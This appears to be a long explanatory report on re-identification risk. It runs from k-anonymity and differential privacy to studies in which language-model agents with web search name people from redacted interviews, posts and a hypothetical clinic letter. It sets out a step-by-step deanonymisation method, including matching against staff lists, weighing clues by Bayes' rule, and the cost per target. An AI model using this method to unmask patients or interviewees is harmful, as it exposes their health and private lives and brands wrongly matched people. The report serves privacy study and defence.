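Hiding only the 2 doesn't protect it, because anyone can subtract 9 from 11. If the clinic also hides the 9, a reader can still recover the 2 from its column by subtracting 11 from 13. To protect one small number while keeping the totals, the clinic has to hide all four counts. Hiding four cells would be a minor loss in a table of twenty villages, but here it leaves only the totals.

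Subtraction also works between publications. If the clinic reports 36 patients one month and 37 the next, an islander who noticed someone new in the waiting room may have learned that person's diagnosis.

### Undoing the blur

Cohen reports that privacy researchers have little confidence in k-anonymity, but many policymakers and practitioners still trust it. Its defenders blame known failures on poor preparation by non-experts. They also assume that k-anonymity would protect people if the data holder treated every column as a quasi-identifier. Cohen set out to refute both arguments.

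Downcoding, the attack on the second of these, recovers blurred values from the released table alone. Suppose a program that hides no more than it must to reach k = 2 releases two rows that match in every column, with the sex hidden in both. If both patients had been the same sex, the program could have left it visible and the rows would still have matched, so one must be a man and the other a woman. Cohen proves that for some kinds of data this reasoning defeats every program that generalises no more than necessary along a fixed hierarchy, such as village to region to country. In one construction, the attacker recovers hidden details in a constant fraction of all rows.

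The proofs apply to tables with many columns and particular patterns of data. Cohen did not test the attack on real de-identification software, and knew of no package that guarantees that it blurs the data as little as possible. So the result refutes a general claim about k-anonymity, but doesn't show that an ordinary hospital release would fail this way.

Cohen's other attack used real data. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on their online courses, with k = 5, under the supervision of professors with expertise in privacy. The universities had protected separate sets of columns, such as a student's sex, birth year, country and number of forum posts in a single course, but not the sets in combination. When Cohen combined them, 7.1% of students were unique. Allowing for students who had left questions blank, 1.9% were certainly unique.

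Cohen paid about $120 for a month's subscription to a LinkedIn search service and looked for 135 students whose course certificates made them stand out. Cohen identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%, but could not check the matches because an ethics board had ruled out contacting the students. In each case, the data revealed a course that the student had failed to finish. The success rate was low partly because the search depended on people listing their certificates in a profile that Cohen could see.

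Classmates could have identified students more easily. Among students who had posted in the forums, 120 had a unique combination of post counts across their courses, and at least 23 classmates could have recognised each of them. Like Patient A's colleagues, these classmates are insiders, and the publishers had considered only what classmates could see in one course at a time.

### The defence of 2025

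Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez think critics have dismissed k-anonymity too soon. They argue that downcoding works only against minimum generalisation, which is hard to compute and which data holders very rarely use. Practical programs generalise more than necessary, delete values, or replace each person's age with the average for their class, and a reader can't reverse any of these changes.

They are probably right about common practice, and Cohen's own remarks about the software support them. Their argument about computation is weaker, because the attack needs only a blurring of the table that has no unnecessary step. Cohen distinguishes this, which is tractable, from the best possible blurring, which is hard to find. Deletion doesn't always prevent the attack either, as the example of the two hidden sexes shows.

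Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez suggest treating every column as a quasi-identifier if the data holder can't safely rule any out. They accept that this makes the data less useful. This approach would not help the three men with depression, because their rows already match in every column, including the diagnosis.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer probabilistic k-anonymity, which requires that an intruder have at most a 1/k chance of correctly linking any person to their record. This limit must hold whatever named dataset the intruder has, and even if the intruder knows how the holder altered the table, so any method that a reader can reverse fails by definition. For k = 3, a holder could sort patients into groups of three and shuffle their ages and villages at random within each group, which leaves the overall distribution of ages intact. This is a better definition, but it specifies only the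 result, so the holder must prove that a given method achieves it. It also limits only linking. If all three men in a group have depression, an intruder who knows that someone is in the group learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez therefore recommend adding l-diversity or t-closeness.

Neither version of k-anonymity deals well with overlapping releases, and its defenders largely agree with its critics on this. Suppose the clinic's table puts Patient A in a class of four women from the south, and a survey of school staff puts her in a class of five teachers. If she is the only person in both classes, a reader who knows that she took part in both can identify her record in each. Sweeney (2002) warned in *K-Anonymity* that releases which satisfy the definition remain open to attack unless the holder follows certain accompanying policies. Domingo-Ferrer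 and Sánchez conclude that the method isn't suitable for repeated releases about the same people, such as a clinic's annual tables.

### Letters have no columns

K-anonymity assumes a table with a fixed list of quasi-identifiers, which a letter doesn't have. It also works poorly on data with very many fields, as Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*.

A letter is an extreme case of such data. Since about 12 halvings are enough to get from 4,000 islanders to one, almost every letter of any length will be unique. To make three letters 3-anonymous in the strict sense, the clinic would have to remove every identifying detail that all three didn't share. What remained might say that the patient was an adult who had seen a doctor. (Less drastic ways of rewriting text have their own section.)

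One can still ask how many people in the world fit the description in a letter, and researchers have begun to use language models to estimate the number. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, built a method for this called BRANCH. It multiplies shares, as in the estimate for Patient A, but accounts for details that tend to occur together. A language model puts the personal details in a text in order and identifies which depend on which. It then turns each detail into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and answers from what it learned in training. A program multiplies the population by all the answers to get k.

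Dependencies between attributes matter. For a post by someone who was autistic and had social anxiety, a model that simply reasoned step by step used a 10% rate for social anxiety, though the rate among autistic people is about 50%.

Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations for which annotators had worked out reference values of k by hand. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the reference value 73% of the time, compared with 59% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The ordinary method also made more large overestimates of k, which are dangerous because they make a risky text look safe. In one case it estimated 2,500,000 when the reference value was 1.

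Wide variation between repeated runs gives some warning of a bad estimate. Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH five times on each Reddit post with another model, GPT-4o. The average estimate was within a factor of five for 86% of the posts on which the runs roughly agreed, compared with 49% of those on which they varied widely.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The scoring is too generous for a small community. If five people fit a letter, any estimate from 1 to 25 counts as correct, but a custodian would treat an estimate of 1 very differently from an estimate of 25. There are no statistics on how many islanders lost a brother in a ferry accident. BRANCH's instructions are to use details whose frequency a model can feasibly estimate, so it may leave out the detail that identifies Patient A.

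Zheng and colleagues use k = 1 to mean that someone who knows about the events in the text, and knows a person who fits the other details, could identify the writer, not that anyone on the internet could. This definition is useful for a village because it describes what an insider could do.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, use a lighter version of BRANCH to score queries that a small local model has rewritten before sending them to a more powerful chatbot. They warn that nobody has calibrated their estimates against real population statistics, and that the estimates are often too low because the method treats some related details as independent. Low estimates err towards caution, but the estimator's default is more worrying. When it lacks the information to start from a smaller population, it starts from 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. The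 scores hardly changed in most of their experiments, and they suspect that this default may be part of the reason. For letters from the island, a result of "cannot estimate" is better treated as a warning than as a very large k.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy takes a different approach, with no list of quasi-identifiers and no assumption about what a neighbour knows. It applies to a procedure that answers questions about a dataset with some randomness added. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X₁ and X₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

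Pr(answer from X₁ is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer from X₂ is in S).

At ε = 1, adding or removing Patient A's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more protection. The European regulators use similar reasoning to test an inference.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 at ε = 1.

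Noise of this size changes a count of 2,000 people with the condition in a city by about 0.07%, which no health planner would notice. If two people on the island have it, the noise is 70% as large as the count. The published number will be off by more than 1 about 37% of the time and below zero about 7% of the time, so a planner deciding whether to send a specialist to the island would learn almost nothing from it. This inaccuracy is intended, because if the number reliably distinguished two patients from one, anyone who knew about the other patient could tell whether Patient A was included.

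Each additional published answer weakens the protection by a known amount, because the values of ε add up. Ten counts at ε = 1 that all include Patient A have a combined ε of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez object that organisations often choose a very large ε, sometimes above 50, to keep their data useful, and then call the data protected although the guarantee is almost meaningless. They consider differential privacy better suited to answering statistical questions, its original purpose, than to releasing individual records.

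Patient A's letter is an individual record, and everything in it depends on her. To satisfy the definition with a small ε, the clinic would have to add so much noise that the letter could almost as easily have come from another patient's file, and no doctor could use it.

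## How can a language model get from a redacted record to a name?

A language model can get from Patient A's letter to her name in four stages, much as a human investigator would. It picks out clues in the wording, infers facts that the letter doesn't state, finds people who might fit, and compares each of them with the letter. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the task in a similar way so that they could test each part, but a chat assistant may go through all four stages in a single answer.

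### Clues in ordinary wording

Patient A's letter omits the island's name but mentions a population of 4,000, a single secondary school and a ferry accident in 2019, and only one island in the country may fit. A longer letter would contain clues that nobody would think to remove. The doctor might note that the patient missed an appointment because the boat didn't run, or quote a dialect word she used for her pain. Software that looks for names and addresses would leave both in.

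Working out the island from such clues is called attribute inference. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models do it. In one of its examples, someone complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

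For the main experiment, the team took 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours recording by hand what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), with location at 86%. The team estimates that using a model costs a hundredth as much as using human labellers and takes 1/240th of the time.

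The team scored only the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, about two per profile out of a possible eight. The 85% figure is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader on facts that reader could infer, not the share of all facts about a person that a model can work out. However, the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and could look things up for the hardest cases, and GPT-4 could do neither.

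The team also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, dates, ages and organisations, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The tool helped most where writers had stated a fact outright and hardly helped where the clues were subtlest.

Later work has extended attribute inference to photographs, where accuracy rises with a model's general ability, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The bigger change since 2023 is that several teams have built systems that get from attributes to names. Staab and colleagues had only suggested that someone could match the inferred attributes against voter records.

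### Where the candidates come from

Knowing the island narrows the possible matches from a whole country's population to 4,000 people. A model still needs names to compare with the record, and it can get them from what it learned in training, from the web, or from files the user has given it.

Without search, a model relies on its parametric knowledge. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interview transcripts based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. With search switched off, three models named between 15% and 28% of these people, but more than half of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that the models had memorised more about those with a larger web presence. A model has therefore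 probably not learned who teaches at the island's school, though it may well have learned that the school exists.

A search-enabled agent can look for names on the web. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent narrowed down who the user in a set of masked ChatGPT conversations might be. The agent started with a broad group based on rough location and affiliation, then used the user's role and research topic to reach a much smaller one. Clues about publications reduced that group to a few people, and the agent narrowed these to one by checking dated events in the conversations against public career histories.

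Wen and Li found that models often had a candidate name before searching and used search to check it. With Kimi K3, one of the strongest models they tested, this was about as common as finding the name in the results. Without search, Kimi K3 could still name 81% of the people it had identified before searching, but only 25% of those it had found by searching. Patient A would almost certainly be in the second group, so search would expose her only if it returned a page about her. Once the right name appeared in the results, the models gave it as their answer 91% of the time, but even the best model retrieved it for only 53% of the transcripts. If the school has no staff page and the newspaper's archive is not online, an agent might identify the island but not her.

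Files from the user can fill this gap. Suppose the school's office manager asks for help arranging cover and uploads an occupational health report about "Patient A", the staff list and last year's absence records. The list names every teacher, including those who have never appeared online, and one teacher's absences may match the appointments in the report. The model could then identify her without a search or any information about her from training.

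For people with little online presence, a list such as an employer's staff list is probably the most important source of candidates. Patient A is on her employer's list even if she doesn't use social media. A staff list is also short, which makes the comparison easier. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, their system found 90% of people among ten candidates and 55% among 89,000, and nine in ten of its answers were correct in both cases. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), which gives a model ten candidate names for each hidden one, cautions that such a test measures what an attacker can do with a shortlist, not re-identification in a population. That caveat is fair, but the office manager already has a shortlist.

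Ko and colleagues tested whether models could match a person across two supplied files. They invented pairs of tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Each table had ten rows, and exactly one person appeared in both. When asked to find the shared person without being told who it was, GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 92%. These figures may overstate how well the models would match a letter to a staff list, which is messier than comparing two tidy tables with five columns in common.

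An experiment on court rulings shows that re-identification can depend much more on the available files than on the model. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, asked a small model to restore details that annotators had masked. With a collection of case summaries, legal reports and articles, it restored at most 7.5% of the direct identifiers exactly. When the collection included the original rulings, it restored up to 81.5%, and a version of the model without special training in reasoning restored 77%. This is an extreme case because the original rulings, unlike a staff list, contain the masked details word for word.

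### Weighing the clues

Once the model has a list of candidates, it compares each one with the record. Lermen and colleagues did this in two steps. They ranked the candidates by overall similarity, then had a language model read the closest ones and choose. When they allowed only one wrong name in a hundred, ranking alone identified 4.4% of the Hacker News users, and adding the second step raised this to 45.1%.

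Close reading helps because weak clues add up. Suppose the clinic has cut the diagnosis and the brother's death from the letter, and the staff list leaves two women in their forties, Ms Lund and Ms Holm, who seem equally likely. The letter mentions rowing. Ms Lund comes from a rowing family, so a letter about her would be five times as likely to mention it as a letter about Ms Holm. It also mentions an evening class, which favours Ms Lund by 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each clue:

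1 × 5 × 4 = 20

The odds are now 20 to 1 that the letter is about Ms Lund, a probability of about 95%. Either clue alone would have given 83% or less.

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent for a given candidate. If the evening class is a rowing class, the second clue mostly repeats the first, and the odds stay close to 5 to 1. A language model doesn't normally do this calculation, and may just output a name with a confidence rating of "high". But the calculation shows how a record with no striking detail can still justify a confident answer.

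### When the right person is not on the list

Patient A left the school last summer and so isn't on this year's staff list. The letter is therefore about neither woman, but the odds are still 20 to 1 because they compare only Ms Lund with Ms Holm.

A more careful reader would have allowed for somebody missing from the list. Suppose this reader gives a 5% chance to a teacher who has left, who rowed for the island and taught an evening class. (All the figures are invented, but they keep the same 5 to 1 and 4 to 1.)

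| Subject of the letter | Chance before the clues | Chance her letter would mention rowing | Chance it would mention an evening class | Chance after the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Lund | 47.5% | 10% | 8% | 23% |
| Ms Holm | 47.5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| The teacher who left | 5% | 50% | 50% | 76% |

The letter is still 20 times as likely to be about Ms Lund as about Ms Holm, but the chance that it is about Ms Lund has fallen from 95% to 23%. Neither clue fitted Ms Lund especially well, but both fitted Ms Holm worse.

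An attacker can decline to answer when the two best candidates score about the same, as one attack in *The Text Beside the Image* does. That wouldn't help here, because Ms Lund scores far above the only alternative. A high similarity score also doesn't show that the right person is among the candidates. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues found that the best match's score was hardly better than chance at separating people who had a true match in the pool from people who didn't.

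They also give a formula for how absent people affect an attack's reliability. Let π be the share of records whose subject is among the candidates. Of those subjects, the attack names a share t correctly and a share f wrongly. For a share a of the absent subjects, it names somebody anyway. The proportion of its answers that are right is then

πt / (πt + πf + (1 − π)a).

If an attack has t = 60%, f = 5% and a = 5%, 92% of its answers are right when every subject is on the list, but only 55% are right when one in ten is.

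When few people have a match, attackers can limit wrong identifications by answering only when they are very sure. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of those who did while keeping nine in ten of its answers correct. This is hard to accept because the system could then give a name for only about one in a million people without a match, and a test with 5,000 such people can't measure a rate that low. The result for more common matches is better supported.

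When a model fails to identify the right person, it often names someone else. Wen and Li found that when the right person was in the search results but the model settled on another answer, it named a specific, unrelated person 82% of the time.

### Why this is different from memorisation

A language model can work out who Patient A is from a letter it first reads when a user pastes it in, even if the letter was written that morning and so was not in its training data. This is different from memorisation, in which a model repeats passages from its training data, such as somebody's email address. Much of the public worry about language models and privacy concerns memorisation.

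Memory and inference can overlap, since the model needs general knowledge from training to connect a hook turn with Melbourne, and that knowledge may include a public figure's biography. But the link between the record and the person is new. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments and found nothing beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Reddit and Hacker News are in most training data, so memory may have helped their system. But they point out that its results improved substantially when they let the models reason for longer, which memory alone wouldn't explain.

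The distinction affects which protections work. Keeping the clinic's letters out of training data prevents a model from reciting them, but offers no protection once somebody gives the model a letter. Most research has addressed other problems. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or direct leaks of users' chats. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference, leaks through agents and the gathering of scattered public facts.

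### What is new since the Netflix attack

The researchers who matched Netflix's film ratings to named users had to choose a similarity score and decide how far apart two matching dates could be. Ko and colleagues repeated the attack with agents that had only plain-language instructions. The agents had to find one user among 1,000 from a few slightly altered ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded more than 97% of the time. The agents were not consistently more accurate than the original method, so the clearer change is that they could carry out the attack without anyone designing a matching method.

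The older method also needs data arranged in columns. To apply it to Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they knew a given programming language. The method found 0.1% of the people they were looking for. Their own system, which worked from summaries of what people had written, found more than half at the same reliability. Letters, interviews and court rulings were safer when an attacker had to turn them into a table first.

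Lermen and colleagues, like Staab and colleagues, think that the models mostly use signals a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the change is in the cost. Their web-searching agent cost between $1 and $4 per person and took minutes to do work that could take an investigator hours. An attacker still has to take one person at a time, as Ford and colleagues point out, but at $4 each, someone could try a thousand letters for $4,000. Patient A's neighbours gain little from this, but a stranger no longer needs to know the island or spend an afternoon searching.

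## How often do models with web search name the right person?

In experiments published in 2026, models with web search named the right person in about 3% to 67% of cases. Much of that gap comes from differences in who was tested. The lowest figure is for a broad set of professionals, and the highest is for people who had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles.

### Scientists and their papers

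In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted some details. The interviewer asked each of the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. A research project is an unusually strong quasi-identifier because researchers try to do something nobody else has done and then publish it under their own names.

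Li (2026) tried to recover those names in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. A model first picked out the 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work. For each one, an agent searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each candidate from "very low" to "very high". Li repeated the search until it produced no new "very high" ratings. Seven interviews had a candidate with that rating. Li compared each of the seven with the matching publication and accepted six matches. The seventh scientist was apparently describing a paper still under review, though the agent had found earlier papers by much the same team. Processing each interview cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

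Six matches out of 24 is 25%, but out of all 125 scientists it is about 5%. The matches were to publications, which don't always identify one person. A thesis has a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Li had no answer key, so the count depends on Li's judgement. It could be too high if a match was a coincidence, or too low if the agent found the right paper but gave it a lower rating.

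A match could harm the scientists, because some had doubted their own technical skills or criticised their collaborators, and some had described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take the dataset down and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified in the dataset's description what the consent covered, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

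This is a reasonable answer to whether Anthropic was allowed to publish, but a weaker one to whether the participants understood the risk. A scientist can leave out a university's name, but can hardly describe a research project without giving details that might identify them. Li also notes that the script for the general workforce interviews promised that answers would not be "personally attributed". The collaborators whom some scientists criticised had presumably not consented to anything.

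### Tests with an answer key

Lermen and colleagues first tested their agent on people who weren't anonymous, so that they could know for certain when it was right. They took 338 Hacker News users who had put a LinkedIn address in their public profile. A model summarised everything each user had posted, removing names, handles and personal websites but leaving in employers, cities, hobbies and even the names of colleagues. The agent then searched the web using this summary. The team ran two smaller tests on Reddit users in the same way, and also tested the agent on 33 of Anthropic's scientists.

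| People | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing their careers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed by Anthropic | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 82% |

For nearly everyone else, the agent gave no name. The last row again relies on human judgement. In the two "wrong" cases, the team noticed that the scientist's transcript contradicted the academic profile the agent had found.

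The Hacker News result is probably the least typical, although it is the one people are most likely to quote. These users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, and people who do that tend not to be careful about what else they reveal. Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. The agent also had each user's whole posting history, which is usually far longer than a clinic's letter. In the career group, where the text was less distinctive, many users wrote about software engineering in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project, and the agent mostly declined to answer.

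An attack's **recall** is the share of people it names correctly, and its **precision** is the share of the names it gives that are right. Both measures are needed because an attack that gives a name for every record may identify many people but also produce too many wrong names to be trusted. Giving a name only when the match is certain may avoid errors but identify very few people.

Suppose an attacker has 100 letters, and all 100 patients are on a list of possible names. For each letter, a program gives one name and a confidence score. If the attacker keeps the 50 most confident answers and 45 are right, precision is 90% (45 of 50) and recall is 45% (45 of 100). If the attacker keeps only the top 20 and all of them are right, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 20%. One can compare two attacks fairly by measuring their recall at the same precision, such as 90%.

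The web-searching agent produced only one such pair of numbers per group. To vary the cut-off, Lermen and colleagues built the staged system described in the previous section, which also rates its confidence in each match. Its "search" stage searches a fixed pool of profiles, not the web. They tested the system on three sets of matched profiles.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
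|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 89,000 | 55% | 45% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to their newer ones | 10,000 | 67% | 38% |
| Match film fans across Reddit forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Recall on the LinkedIn task rose to 68% at 90% precision when the pool held only 1,000 candidates. In all three tasks, the pool always included the right profile, so these are best-case figures for an attacker.

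The film result is low because the team had reduced each profile to film reviews, and nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. With the same method, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common. More overlapping detail made users easier to match, so a thick file on Patient A should be much easier to match than a single letter, even if no page in it looks identifying.

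The LinkedIn task also runs in an unusual direction, from a known person to their anonymous writing. An employer with a leaked set of files and one employee in mind might search the same way.

### 822 people whose names the researchers knew

Wen and Li first ran an agent over all 1,250 Anthropic interviews, and it produced a confident candidate for 124. In 60 of these it had found only Anthropic's published dataset, and in three it had found a business. A second look at the 60 brought the number of interviews with a named person to 72. Wen and Li then repeated each search and kept the 42 names that at least three of four runs agreed on. A separate method added one more, making 43 of 1,250, or 3.4%. Even these names are uncertain, because nobody outside Anthropic has an answer key to check them against.

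AgentDoxx covers 822 people who had introduced themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA. For each person, a model collected facts from the pages they had linked to, then wrote an interview in which they discuss using AI at work. The model was told to hint at names and employers without stating them, and human reviewers redacted any it stated anyway. About half of the collected facts appeared in the interviews, directly or by implication. When 30 people judged a mix of these and real Anthropic interviews, they identified which were real and which were generated 49% of the time, no better than chance.

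They then told the models to identify each interviewee, in 15 configurations that differed in the model, how much it could reason and whether it could search. Models with search could run up to ten searches, and the researchers removed any results from r/IAmA. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes identify people during harmless tasks too, which a later section covers.

The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews, compared with 15% to 28% for three models without search. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use. More searching didn't reliably improve accuracy, as the top five took from 41 to 258 seconds per interview and were almost equally accurate. The two models that the researchers tested at different reasoning settings did better with more reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6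 Terra went from 39% to 48%, and its smaller GPT-5 Mini from 25% to 39%. The main obstacle was retrieval, since the models named the right person about 91% of the time once the right name appeared in a search result.

An accuracy of 48% somewhat overstates how useful a typical answer was, because a model could offer several names and succeeded if any was right. For the six strongest search-enabled configurations, between 18% and 45% of the names offered were correct. When Wen and Li counted only the names in which the models rated their own confidence "high" or "very high", that share rose to between 89% and 97%.

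This is arguably the most worrying number in the study. An attacker with a thousand transcripts doesn't know which of the model's guesses are right, and checking them would take a lot of work if most were wrong. If the model's own ratings can separate the good guesses from the bad, the attacker can avoid most of that work.

The ratings' reliability varied between models and depended on whether the model had search. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 97% of the names it rated "very high" but only 44% of those it rated "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right on 99% of its "very high" names with search and 55% without. An attacker who learned to trust "high" ratings from one model could be badly misled by the same rating from another.

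### Why professors were easier than actors

In AgentDoxx, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, averaged across all configurations. This is surprising if one expects the most famous people to be the easiest to name. When the models gave a confident name, it was right 90% of the time for professors and 48% for actors.

Wen and Li attribute the difference between professors and actors to what public indexes contain. A professor's university, field and publications are online, and together they usually fit one person, but an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast. The interviews may also account for part of the difference, since those about actors included a smaller share of the collected facts. The researchers did not separate the two effects.

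If that explanation is right, a model can identify someone who isn't well known, as long as a searchable page links a distinctive combination of facts to that person's name. A staff page that lists one chemistry teacher at an island school does this about as well as a university website.

### What happened when the researchers added protections

The tests of defences used 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, ranging from some that only one model could solve to some that nearly all could, so the starting accuracy below is 75% rather than 48%. The figures are averages over 12 configurations, all but one of which had search. The configuration without search, a version of GPT-4.1 Mini, started at 11%, and the strongest started at 97%.

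| Protection | Share of characters changed | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that a model trained on earlier attacks picks out | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Leave the text alone and tell the model not to identify anyone | 0 | 21.6% |

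After entities were masked, at least one model could still name the subject of 85% of the interviews. The clinic masked Patient A's letter in roughly the same way, and the practice is common for published datasets. Masking gave little protection here because a job described in ordinary words, alongside a project and a time span, contains almost nothing for the software to mask.

That result seems to hold for real text too. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, masked entities in 53 real Anthropic interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. Three models with web search still identified 26, 27 and 40 of them.

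False details worked much better than masking, and they stopped every model on 44 of the 143 interviews. But several of the reasoning models noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the right name. False details would also be dangerous in a medical letter. (How to edit such records has its own section.)

The privacy instruction has the lowest average, but its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting fell from 95% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, rose slightly from 43% to 48%.

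Models sometimes left out a name that their searches had found. In 37% of the answers that named nobody, the subject's name had already appeared in the search results, and 58% of those answers still described the person. In one case the model replaced the name with a privacy notice, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions, details that anyone could paste into a search engine.

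The instruction helps the clinic's own staff avoid identifying patients by accident when they use the model. It does not protect against an attacker, who will leave it out. Li reports that people can also evade the safeguards companies build into their models, and an open-weight model may run without any.

### When the name is wrong

When a model fails to identify the right person, it often names someone else. In AgentDoxx, this happened in 81.6% of the cases where the right person was in the search results but the model chose another answer.

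Suppose a model wrongly identifies Ms Lund, a colleague of Patient A, as the person in Patient A's letter, and someone repeats this on the island. People there would then think Ms Lund has a disease she doesn't have. She could deny it, but she couldn't easily disprove it without showing people her own medical records. An employer or an insurer might act on the claim without telling her. The mistake does little to protect Patient A, because a colleague who reads the letter can still recognise her. Wen and Li similarly argue that a defence that steers the attacker to an unrelated person shifts the harm instead of removing it, which counts especially against using false details as a defence.

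Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower for ordinary people than in their tests, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to err more often on an average profile. Even if they are right, a smaller share of the names would be correct. Their agent named the wrong person for about 7% of Hacker News users. If it also named the wrong person for 7% of the island's patients, and the right person for only 5%, more than half of its names would be wrong.

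A test from November 2026 suggests that re-identification is a realistic worry. EU law requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. The anonymisation removes user identifiers and exact times, deletes queries that contain rare terms, and breaks each person's history into fragments of at most three related queries. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find named people in this data. They took most of their targets from public event programmes, built profiles of them, and had Google's Gemini look for searches that matched, such as those of a conference speaker abroad logging in to a university back home.

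The attack targeted 98,501 people and sent Google 1,972 suspected matches to check. Google confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not settle the other 761, often because the user had not signed in. So the attack found about one target in a thousand, and about 92% of the matches that Google could settle were wrong. Even when a person reviewed Gemini's suggestions before submitting them, only 16% of the settled matches were right, compared with 7% without review.

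Alphabet paid for this study and Google checked the answers, which is normally a reason for caution. But Alphabet had earlier reported that its own testers could identify people in a draft of the data in under two hours, so it did not obviously want a low success rate. If every unsettled match were correct, the rate would still be only 0.87% of targets.

Three short queries contain far less information than an interview or a clinic's letter, so the 0.094% figure is a poor guide to how often a model could name Patient A. The wrong matches are more relevant. With little evidence and a long list of names, the model found plausible matches for nearly 2,000 people, but most of the matched searches were someone else's.

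### From public profiles to an island

None of these rates is an estimate for the general population, and Wen and Li warn against treating theirs that way. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a public page because the researchers required one. The Hacker News users had LinkedIn profiles, and the scientists Li identified had published. A fisherman on Patient A's island may have none of these, and then a model can't retrieve his name, however well it reasons.

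But people with no website of their own still appear on other people's. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney used newspaper stories about hospital visits in Washington State to search the state's anonymised hospital records, and found the matching record 43% of the time. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a later study, gives the count as 35 of 81 people. It tried the same method in two largely rural states, where news stories led to a single hospital record for 28% of the people named in Maine and 34% in Vermont.

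These percentages cover only people whose accident or illness made the news, and the researchers matched tables without a language model. They still show that ordinary people can leave information that helps identify them without ever going online. Newspapers in small places also report more minor events. A local paper might report a broken leg on the island that a city paper would leave out, and an obituary for Patient A's brother would probably list her among the surviving family.

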